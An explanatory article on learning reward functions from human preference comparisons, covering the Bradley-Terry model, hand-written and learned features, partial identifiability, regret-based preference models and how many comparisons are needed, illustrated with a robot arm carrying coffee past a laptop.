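# Feature-based reward learning from human preference data

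## What are reward functions, features and preference data?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or course of action a number for how good it is. A planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that improves behaviour by trial and error) then searches for behaviour with a high score. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot write the rule themselves. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could state the exact trade-off.

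Feature-based reward learning builds the reward from a small number of features. A feature is a number that measures one aspect of a situation, such as the distance to an obstacle. The main alternative is to train a neural network to compute the reward directly from the full description of the situation.

### A cup, a laptop and a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and its owner wants the cup kept upright and away from the laptop. Robotics researchers have worked with versions of this scene for almost a decade. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) had people correct an arm's motion by pushing it in three tasks: cup orientation, distance to the table and laptop avoidance. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still uses a simulated arm that carries coffee past a laptop.

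A state is a full description of the scene at one moment. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), 27 numbers give the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects, and a rotation matrix records which way the hand points. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete trip from the cupboard to the table. Most methods score a trajectory by adding up the rewards of its states.

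The theory assumes that the owner's preferences come from some reward function, called the true reward. It can't be observed directly, so experimenters know it only when they write it themselves. Bajcsy and colleagues did this because each participant might have had a different objective in mind. They fixed one objective and showed participants the motion it required.

Preference data consist of comparisons in which a person watches two trajectories and states which is better. Comparing is easier than giving a demonstration, which requires the skill to steer a seven-jointed arm, and easier than giving a numerical score, which people do unreliably. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds on average to answer. However, a choice between two options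 carries at most one bit of information, so a method that needs thousands of bits to determine a reward needs thousands of answers. This is a large part of why the form of the reward matters.

### From choices to a reward

To learn from comparisons, a system needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests:

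P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two trajectories, and the formula depends only on their difference. If the difference is zero, the person picks A half the time. If A's reward is 2 higher, the person picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, and a difference of 4 raises that to 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

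To learn from preferences, the system starts with some reward function, uses the formula to compute the probability of each choice people made, and adjusts the reward function to make those choices more probable. The usual error measure is the negative logarithm of that probability. With a reward difference of 2 in A's favour, the error is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B, so a confident wrong prediction is penalised far more than a confident right one. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), which asks people to compare two single states, codes a tie ("equivalent") as 0.5, halfway between the values for preferring one state or the other.

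The model simplifies human judgement. It implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is much better, but real people sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, the 88% above falls to 84%, and the prediction cannot exceed 95%, however large the difference in reward. The standard formula also leaves out attention. As Merker and colleagues point out, it assumes the person responds to the whole reward, even if they looked only at the laptop and never noticed the tilt of the cup.

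### Two ways to write the reward

Bobu and colleagues give formulas for both of the owner's concerns. Let *d* be the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's hand and the laptop. The laptop feature is max(0.3 − *d*, 0). It is 0.3 when the hand is directly above the laptop, shrinks as the hand moves away, and is 0 beyond 30 centimetres. The tilt feature is 1 minus the upward component of the direction the cup points. It is 0 for an upright cup and 1 for a cup on its side.

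A weight sets how much a feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. Both features grow as things get worse, so the owner's weights on them are negative. Suppose the weights are −4 for the laptop and −2 for tilt. Trajectory A stays clear of the laptop but leans the cup by about 26 degrees in ten states, so its tilt feature totals 1.0 and its reward is −2. Trajectory B keeps the cup upright but spends five states only 10 centimetres from the laptop, so its laptop feature totals 1.0 and its reward is −4. A's reward is higher by 2, so the owner should choose it about 88% of the time.

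The most common form of feature-based reward is a weighted sum of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses the same notation for this reward and its alternative, the full-state reward, in which a neural network maps the state directly to a number.

| | Feature-based reward | Full-state reward |
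|---|---|---|
| Reward of one state *s* | w₁φ₁(*s*) + w₂φ₂(*s*) | f(*s*; θ), a neural network |
| Input | Tilt of the cup, nearness to the laptop | The position of every joint and object |
| What the data must settle | Two weights | All the network's parameters θ |
| What the reward can express | Trade-offs between tilt and nearness | Almost any preference over states |

In the table φ₁ and φ₂ are the features and w₁ and w₂ their weights. The gap in the third row is wide. The network that Bobu and colleagues trained for comparison has two layers of 128 units, which comes to roughly 20,000 parameters. Even the count of two weights overstates the task on the other side. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, note that only the direction of the weight vector matters, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of trajectories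 unchanged. (It does change the choice probabilities. Double both of the owner's weights and the predicted 88% becomes 98%, so under the Bradley-Terry model the overall scale expresses how consistently the person chooses.)

Mehta and Losey also observe that the weighted sum is a special case of the network, because a network that takes the features as input along with the state can reproduce any weighted sum of them. A weighted sum can't reproduce every network, because the features discard information about the state that nothing computed from them can recover. If the owner also dislikes the arm passing close to someone's face, no combination of tilt and laptop distance can express that preference, because proximity to people is a missing feature.

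A third form, between these two, is a non-linear function of features. Suppose the laptop matters only when the cup is open, a case that *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) tests. A weighted sum of "near the laptop" and "cup is open" cannot capture this, because it penalises nearness by the same amount whether or not the cup is open. One remedy is to combine the features with a more flexible function. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Biyik, Huynh and colleagues) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can take on many curved shapes. The other is to keep the weighted sum and define a feature for the combination, here "near the laptop with an open cup". Shi and Knox take this second approach, which they trace to the founding work on learning rewards from behaviour. They keep the reward linear partly for practical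 reasons. A weighted sum is easy to read, and their method for choosing questions relies on geometry that makes sense only for linear rewards.

### Where features come from

The oldest source of features is an engineer who writes them by hand. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) starts from four hand-written features for a driving simulator, which cover staying in lane, keeping speed, heading, and avoiding collisions. The speed feature, for example, is −(*v* − 1)², which peaks when the car travels at the target speed of 1. Such formulas are transparent, but someone has to think of everything any user might care about and write a formula for it.

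People can also teach features directly. Bobu and colleagues had a person guide the arm from above the laptop outwards, and they call the recording a feature trace. A small network could then learn "nearness to the laptop" from it before anyone taught the reward. A system can instead learn features from data that people supply for other purposes. Katz and colleagues trained a neural network on each driver's comparisons to produce a fifth feature alongside the four written ones.

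Language models have recently become another source of features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user tells the robot "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a language model names the feature that the robot lacks and writes the code to compute it. The weights still come from demonstrations. This makes some sense, because an instruction like this shows what matters far more clearly than how much it matters.

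### A short history

The field began by learning from demonstrations rather than comparisons. In 2000 Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function behind observed good behaviour. For large state spaces, they approximated the reward as a linear function. They also found that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. This problem remains in the field. They called it degeneracy, and later writers usually call it ambiguity.

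Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform about as well as an expert without identifying the expert's reward weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the expected reward of any way of behaving equals the weights times its expected feature totals. A learner whose expected totals lie within a small distance ε of the expert's will therefore score within ε of the expert, for every weight vector of length at most 1. The robot arm could match its owner's typical amounts of tilt and laptop proximity and do as well as the owner by the owner's standard, without anyone discovering the weights. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. Their guarantee also depends on the features, because if part of the true reward lies outside them, the possible loss grows with the size of that part.

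In the mid-2010s deep networks began to replace hand-written features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first replaced the weighted sum with a network, then extended it to raw input when the states formed a regular grid. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained networks directly on the states of physical robots, one of which learned to place a dish gently in a rack. They wanted to spare engineers the work of designing features, but acknowledged that flexible networks lack the structure that hand-designed features impose. They added two penalties during training to make up for some of that structure.

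Learning from comparisons went through the same change. Earlier preference-based work had used rewards linear in hand-coded features, on problems with about four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues trained reward networks for Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, using human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Their approach later spread to language models, where a network called a reward model scores written answers. Hand-written features remained in use, however. In the same year, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used them to learn driving preferences, choosing each question so that the answer would rule out as many candidate rewards as possible.

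A more recent approach learns the features in a separate step. Bobu and colleagues argue that end-to-end training must learn what matters and how much it matters at the same time, from data that give only indirect evidence of what matters. Someone who demonstrates a path around the laptop may happen to hold the cup upright throughout, or to move in a curve, and a flexible network can explain the demonstration by either of these instead of by the distance from the laptop. Mehta and Losey, also in 2022, drew a different conclusion and gave up predefined features, because a robot on a factory floor will face tasks whose features nobody has programmed.

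Whether structure is worth its restrictions depends on how we judge the reward. Structured and unstructured rewards can differ in how many answers they need from people to reach a given accuracy, how well they generalise when somebody moves the laptop to a part of the desk that no training trajectory visited, and how much doubt they leave about what the owner values. The last is the hardest to test, because a reward can predict every choice the owner made and still depend on the wrong feature.

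## Why do many reward functions fit the same preferences?

Suppose the owner of the coffee-carrying arm has answered a thousand comparisons, and a learned reward function predicts every answer. Many other reward functions will predict them too. Some differ from the learned one in ways that never affect a choice, so no further question could distinguish them. Others predict different answers, but only to questions nobody has asked yet. Still others fit because the owner's choices may not reflect their values in the way the system assumes. The owner might judge how well the arm moved rather than what it achieved, or make systematic mistakes. Collecting more answers helps rule out only the second group.

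### What unlimited comparisons leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. Reward functions that produce identical data belong to the same group, and no amount of data from that source can show which member of the group is the true reward. They call this division of all reward functions an invariance partition. When the groups have more than one member, the reward is only partially identifiable.

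The intended use of a reward also divides reward functions into groups. If the owner only wants the arm to move well, all rewards that make the same movements best are interchangeable. Ambiguity is harmless when all rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result in the intended use. If f(R) is the data and g(R) the result, then f(R₁) = f(R₂) must imply g(R₁) = g(R₂). Doubling a reward, for example, does not change which trip is best, but it does change the predictions of the owner's answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies the same approach to comparisons with four possible answers. It first identifies which rewards produce the same pattern of answers, then establishes what a learner can guarantee despite the ambiguity.

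The best-known harmless change is potential shaping, which Ng and co-authors introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and gives 0 to states where the task ends. The shaped reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* with action *a* is

R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount rate, a factor that makes later rewards count for less. Most of the additions cancel along a trajectory, because each state's potential is added when the arm arrives and subtracted when it leaves. For example, suppose γ is 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the table in metres. Shaping then adds 1.2 to every complete trip that starts 1.2 metres away, whether direct or roundabout. Since all these trips gain the same amount, the predicted choices between them don't change, and neither does the best trip. But shaping can change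 the predicted choices between clips from the middle of a trip, because it adds 0.5 if the arm moves half a metre closer to the table during the clip and subtracts 0.5 if it moves half a metre away.

What comparisons reveal about the reward function therefore depends on what people compare and how they choose. Skalse and colleagues proved the following results for unlimited data. In these results, a transition is a single step from one state to the next.

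| What people compare | How they choose | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, from any point | Bradley-Terry model | Only the reward of impossible transitions |
| Complete trajectories from a starting state | Bradley-Terry model | Potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential; the reward of unreachable transitions |
| Clips of any length, from any point | Always the higher total | At least the overall scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of single-step rewards and leaves zero at zero |
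| Complete trajectories from a starting state | Always the higher total | At least the same shaping, the overall scale and unreachable transitions |
| Gambles over complete trajectories | Always the higher expected total | Exactly the same shaping, the overall scale and unreachable transitions |

People who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their reward function than people who never do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are in reward, whereas a perfect chooser reveals only which is better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action earns 0, and a risky action earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better if the prize is worth 11, because it then averages +0.5, but worse if the prize is worth 9, because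 it then averages −0.5. In both cases a perfect chooser ranks the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so these comparisons can't show which action is better.

In principle, how often a person makes mistakes would show how much the prize is worth to them. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they would pick the safe outcome over the prize about once in 8,100 questions if the prize is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. Few experiments could measure that difference. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy choices rely heavily on the exact form of the noise.

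Unreachable transitions sound unimportant, but they matter as soon as the environment changes. If the laptop stood in the same spot during every training trip, states with the laptop elsewhere were unreachable, and the comparisons put no limit on their reward. What the system predicts there depends on the form of its reward, which is one way a restriction to features can narrow the candidates. Demonstrations leave even more open. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action's likely results change between training and use, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can assign that action any expected value at all in the new environment. (This assumes that the reward may depend on the state an action leads to.)

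### When a robot should finish but lingers

The most favorable result in the table requires people to compare clips of different lengths, but researchers usually show clips of equal length. They also usually assume that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues show that this combination can hide whether a reward function favors finishing a task or avoiding its end.

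Suppose the owner wants the coffee soon, so the true reward deducts 1 for every step in addition to the penalties for tilt and for nearness to the laptop. Two 20-step clips with total penalties of 2 and 4 then have rewards of −22 and −24. If another reward function has the same penalties but adds 1 per step, the clips' rewards are 18 and 16. The first clip's reward is 2 higher under both functions, so the predicted probability that the owner picks it is 88% under both. Predictions match for every pair of equal-length clips, because adding a constant *c* to each step raises both clips' rewards by *c* times the length.

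But the task ends when the cup reaches the table, and the arm earns nothing after that. Leaving the penalties aside, the true reward is −1 per step, so a trip of 50 steps earns −50, a detour of 500 steps earns −500, and the arm does best to finish quickly. With +1 per step, the same trips earn 50 and 500, and the arm does best if it never puts the cup down.

Comparing a 10-step clip with a 20-step clip would expose the error, because the shorter clip scores higher under the true reward but lower under the false one. The constant is also harmless if every trajectory from a given state has the same length. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why researchers so often make tasks run for a fixed time. In their experiments with tasks that end at a goal, learning under the partial-return assumption failed catastrophically without a workaround, with both simulated and human answers.

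Comparisons of single steps also can't show how much later rewards should count, because they don't depend on the discount rate. This limitation applies to most language model training, which treats each response as one step. The discount rate makes no difference for a single answer, but it could change which reply is best in a long conversation.

### Judging decisions instead of totals

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. Let V*(*s*) be the highest total reward that anyone could still earn from state *s*. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

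regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

The chance of preferring clip A to clip B is then the logistic function of B's regret minus A's. Suppose each step costs 1 and the goal is five steps away, so V*(start) is −5. Clip A moves two steps towards the goal and clip B moves two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. Clip A ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people choose clip A 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what most people would do.

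This difference also breaks the tie between −1 and +1 per step. If each step earned +1, walking away from the goal would not be a mistake, and someone who judged by regret would give different answers. Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge by regret and make unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips of some length, any reward that fits their answers perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true reward. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal one earns the highest expected total.) The proof works because clips without mistakes have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal actions can be read from the top-ranked clips. It holds whether or not people make random errors, and even if the discount rate is unknown.

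The guarantee covers only which behaviour is best in the environment where people compared the clips. It also requires people to recognise good decisions when they see them. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely where people have little expertise.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people judge by regret but the system assumes partial return, the system learns the negative regret of each step and treats it as a reward. This learned reward is equivalent to the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*, so learning it without error would preserve the best behaviour. They offer this to explain why the partial-return assumption works so well in practice despite describing people poorly. However, the learned values contain errors, and if some loop of states ends up with a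 positive total, the agent can gain reward by going round it forever.

### The questions nobody asked

Real data sets are finite, so they can leave many rewards possible. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat each answer as a constraint, and call the rewards that satisfy every constraint so far the feasible set. Suppose the arm's reward has just two weights, for tilt and for nearness to the laptop, and the owner always picks the better trip. The owner prefers a faultless trip to one with a tilt total of 1, so tilt is bad. The owner prefers that tilted trip to one with a laptop total of 1, so a unit of nearness is worse than a unit of tilt. But the owner prefers a laptop total of 1 to a tilt total of 3. After these three answers, the feasible set contains every reward that penalizes tilt and penalizes a unit of nearness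 between one and three times as much as a unit of tilt.

Now the arm must choose between a route with a laptop total of 1 and a route with a tilt total of 2.5. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Here that could lead to either route. They propose choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. If each unit of tilt carries a penalty of 1, the laptop route's penalty is at most 3, which is 0.5 more than the tilted route's. The tilted route's penalty could be 1.5 more than the laptop route's, so the arm should take the laptop route. If even a loss of 0.5 is too much, the owner must answer another question. Calculating the worst possible loss addresses a weakness that Lazzati and Metelli see in the invariance framework, which shows whether ambiguity can cause a failure but not how bad the failure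 would be.

Replacing the two weights with a neural network allows far more reward functions to fit the same answers, so choosing among them requires something besides the data. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses comparisons of clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. It acknowledges that such comparisons don't fix the reward of each step, and adds penalties for large rewards and for rewards that vary sharply over time. These penalties select a smooth reward function, but they are not evidence of what anyone wants. If the owner cares only about the moment when coffee hits the keyboard, the true reward changes sharply at that moment. The penalties also can't separate two aspects that always occur together in the clips.

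### Values or mistakes?

All of these results assume that the link between values and choices is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when a system must infer that link as well. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

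An owner who always keeps the cup upright and away from the laptop could have any of several preferences. The natural explanation is that the owner wants a dry laptop and is fairly good at keeping it dry, but the same behaviour would come from an owner who wants coffee on the laptop and always picks the worst action for that purpose, or from one who wants nothing and moves this way out of habit. Comparisons are ambiguous in the same way. If trajectory A has a reward of −2 and B has a reward of −4, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the owner picks A 88% of the time. The prediction is also 88% if the signs are reversed and the owner tends to pick the worse option. The standard model assumes that the owner tends to pick the better option, and no answer from the owner could test that assumption.

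An agent can't solve the problem by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which implies that, for any policy, some candidate reward makes the agent's loss at least half the worst loss possible under any policy and any reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour also generates it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pair with the habit and no wants is close to this minimum because it adds almost nothing to a program for the behaviour. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. The sensible pair, they argue, is more complex than the minimum because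 it must also specify which behaviour is a mistake. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account has to classify this as a bias and record how strong it is for chocolate and for wine.

That last step is a conjecture, and the weakest part of the argument. Human wants and biases may be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and a complicated account of wants and biases could still be the shortest program that generates that behaviour. The reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, because whatever the sensible pair is, reversing it gives a pair that is almost equally simple.

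Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system can't infer people's preferences without making assumptions about them that it can't derive from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions. People make them about each other all the time. When Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons of routes for a delivery van, they discarded the data of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. They took this as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding rather than a real preference. They had good grounds, because they had taught every participant that hitting a sheep cost 50.

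Teaching people a reward this way also lets researchers test assumptions about choice. The van received a reward of 50 at its destination and a small penalty for each stretch of road. After filtering, the data contained 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average prediction error was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, against 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model assigned people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, and the partial-return model roughly 54%. The regret model describes people's choices better, but far from completely. It also led to near-optimal driving more often when training sets were small, though both models always did so when the sets were large.

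Researchers can also change how people answer so that the answers fit the model better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their answers towards the measure shown. Training people to calculate one of the measures had a similar effect, but only the partial-return training carried over to a different game, perhaps because calculating regret had tired the participants. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. A closer fit did not always produce a better reward function. Answers from people trained on regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than answers from untrained people, but answers from people trained on partial return led to comparatively poor results.

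All these experiments supplied the reward. Nobody can supply the owner's real feelings about coffee and laptops, so applying a tested model to those feelings assumes that people judge their own concerns the way they judged a van's expenses. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly treating people as rational can lead to worse conclusions about their reward than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. It also found that irrational behaviour, when modelled correctly, provides extra information about the reward.

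Some researchers have tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. In simulations, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that this sometimes worked better than assuming perfect or noisily rational choice, for example with simulated people who gave too much weight to the near future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the approach met significant practical difficulties. They doubt that any realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, so they study how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward is also wrong.

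## How much of the ambiguity do features remove?

If the reward depends on a few known features, a handful of comparisons can determine it where thousands would otherwise be needed. This works only if the comparisons vary the features separately and the system has data on how often the owner would choose each option, not just a single choice. Most of the reduction in comparisons comes from the engineer's choice of features, which the owner's answers may never test.

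### One comparison, one equation

Let Φ(A) be the list of trajectory A's feature totals and w the list of weights, so that the weighted sum is w · Φ(A). The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

log(P(person prefers A to B) / P(person prefers B to A)) = w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B))

The left side is the log-odds of the choice. It is 0 for an even split, 1 if the person picks A 73% of the time, and 2 if they pick A 88% of the time. A known choice probability therefore gives one linear equation in the weights. This equation constrains the weights only along the difference between the two options' features, so changing them at right angles to that difference doesn't change the probability. Finding *k* unknown weights requires *k* independent equations, meaning that no feature difference is a weighted sum of the others.

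Suppose an owner's weights are unknown, and each trip is described by its closeness to the laptop and its tilt, in that order. In the first pair, trip A has one unit less closeness than trip B and the same tilt, so the difference is (−1, 0). The owner picks A 88% of the time, which gives −w₁ = 2, so the laptop weight w₁ is −2. In the second pair, A has one unit more closeness and one unit less tilt than B, so the difference is (1, −1). The owner picks A 73% of the time, which gives w₁ − w₂ = 1, so the tilt weight w₂ is −3.

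Those two weights also predict the owner's choice between a new pair. For a pair with difference (2, −1), the log-odds are 2 × (−2) + (−1) × (−3) = −1, so the owner should pick A about 27% of the time. We can get the same prediction without solving for the weights, because the new difference is the second one minus the first, so its log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1. Any new pair whose difference combines the old ones in this way has a definite prediction, even if some weights remain unknown.

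Without the two features, each of the 10,000 states has a separate value. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats this as a special case of the linear reward, in which every option has its own feature. Each comparison of two states fixes the difference between their values, so the comparisons fix all the values (up to a shared constant, which cancels) only when they connect every state to every other, directly or through other states. Connecting 10,000 states takes at least 9,999 comparisons, while two comparisons are enough with the two features.

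### When two features always move together

Suppose instead that the cup tilts on every trip near the laptop and on no others, so every pair in the data differs by (−1, −1). If the owner picks the better trip 88% of the time, then −w₁ − w₂ = 2. The weights must therefore add up to −2, but the data don't determine how that total is divided between them.

| Weights (closeness, tilt) | Prediction for (−1, −1), the pairs in the data | Prediction for (−1, 1), a new pair |
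|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0): only the laptop matters | 88% | 88% |
| (−1, −1): both matter equally | 88% | 50% |
| (0, −2): only tilt matters | 88% | 12% |

A million more answers about the same kind of pair would not rule out any of the three rows. A question about a new pair that trades closeness against tilt would begin to separate them. Tilt and closeness are both in the feature set, so the engineer has left nothing out. A better list of features would not help, because the weights are underspecified by the questions asked.

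### What a bare choice shows

Most data sets record a single choice for each pair, not the probability of that choice. If the owner always picks the better trip, choosing A in the first worked pair shows only that w₁ is at most zero, and choosing A in the second shows only that w₂ is at most w₁. So a unit of tilt is at least as bad as a unit of closeness, but it could be 1.5 times as bad, as in the example, or ten times.

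Perfect choices carry no information about the overall scale of the weights, so *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) places the possible weights on a sphere of radius 1. Each answer rules out the part of the sphere on one side of a plane through its centre. With two features, the sphere is a circle. The owner's first answer leaves 180 degrees of it, and the second leaves an arc of 45 degrees. For the unseen pair with difference (2, −1), the owner should pick A only if tilt is more than twice as bad as closeness. The arc includes weights on both sides of that threshold, so the two answers can't settle the choice, although the two earlier probabilities did.

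The second answer luckily removed three quarters of the remaining weights, gaining two bits of information. The opposite answer would have removed only one quarter, so a learner that considers all the remaining weights equally likely should expect about 0.8 bits from that question. Mirenzi and Admoni show that a learner choosing its own questions can never expect more than one bit per round, and that the number of bits needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features. A teacher who already knows the weights can choose more informative pairs. In their simulations, a teacher who also knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds.

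Brown, Goo and Niekum give a more optimistic figure in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). They measure ambiguity as the volume of weights that fit the answers, and find that log₂(1 / (1 − *x*/100)) random constraints are enough to reduce it by *x* percent. Seven comparisons would therefore remove 99% of the ambiguity, whatever the number of features. But a small volume can still be long in some directions. Narrowing the range tenfold in every direction takes about 3.3 halvings per direction. With the overall scale of the weights fixed, that is four comparisons for two features and almost a hundred for thirty. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can sample such random constraints in practice.

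Slicing also handles wrong answers badly. If the owner presses the wrong key on the first pair, the slice discards every weight that penalises closeness to the laptop, including the true one, and no later answer brings it back. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) finds that methods of this kind are highly vulnerable to false answers unless their designers allow for such errors. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by making weights that conflict with an answer less probable instead of impossible.

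### How many comparisons are enough?

The worked example assumed exact probabilities, but a real system has to estimate them. Suppose the owner answers each of the two questions 100 times, independently. The laptop weight then has a standard error of about 0.3. For the unseen pair, one standard error either side of the predicted 27% gives a range of roughly 20% to 35%. Halving these errors takes four times as many answers.

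Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the reward is linear in known, fixed features, that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the features and weights are bounded. With *k* features and *n* comparisons, the fitted reward's error is then, with high probability, at most proportional to

√(*k* / *n*)

The error here is the typical mistake in the estimated reward difference, averaged over the pairs in the data. Going from 2 features to 20 takes about ten times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states. The same bound applies to whole trajectories once the system adds up the features along each one. The bound loosens quickly as the possible reward differences grow, because someone who almost always picks the same option gives little evidence of how much the two rewards differ.

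*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that no method can improve on this rate in general, because *k*/*n* is the best achievable order for the squared error. It also shows that if only *s* of the *k* weights differ from zero, the best order falls to (*s*/*n*) log(*k*/*s*). With 1,000 candidate features of which 10 matter, that cuts the data requirement to about a twentieth, ignoring constants. Reaching this rate exactly would mean searching through every possible set of 10 features, which is impractical, but a standard penalty on the size of the weights comes close under some conditions on the data.

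For rewards that are not linear in their parameters, such as neural networks, Zhu and colleagues could prove only a weaker bound, which includes a term that stays above zero however much data the system collects. This gap in the proof is not evidence that networks fail. They also show that, with unlimited data, the true parameters minimise a nonlinear reward's training error, though other parameters might too.

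### Covering the right differences

The √(*k*/*n*) bound covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the data, so a system can predict rewards accurately for the compared pairs and still choose badly between options that differ in other ways. In the confounded example above, the estimated sum of the weights can reach any desired accuracy with enough comparisons, but the prediction for (−1, 1) remains arbitrary.

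Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which this problem never goes away. Four options have the feature values (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the true weights are −1 and 0.1. (Their version has a third feature that is always zero.) The last option is the best, with a reward of 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the first two options, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between (1, 0) and (0, 0), is the only evidence about the first feature. About 27% of the time, the person picks the worse option, (1, 0), and the system gives the first feature a positive weight. It then usually chooses one of the first two options and loses at least 1 unit of reward. The average loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many comparisons the data contain.

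They propose a pessimistic method, which keeps every set of weights that the data leave plausible, works out the lowest reward each option could have, and picks the option for which this is highest. It picks (0, 1) because that option's reward depends only on the second weight, which the system has measured well. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the ordinary method's estimates for the compared pairs improved but its choices stayed poor, while the pessimistic method's choices improved.

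This guarantee requires coverage, meaning that the comparisons must vary the features in the directions that matter for the best behaviour. Zhu and colleagues measure coverage with a number Λ, which is large when the best behaviour relies on differences that the data rarely contain. The loss is at most proportional to Λ√(*k*/*n*), and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case. If Λ doubles, the system needs four times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee.

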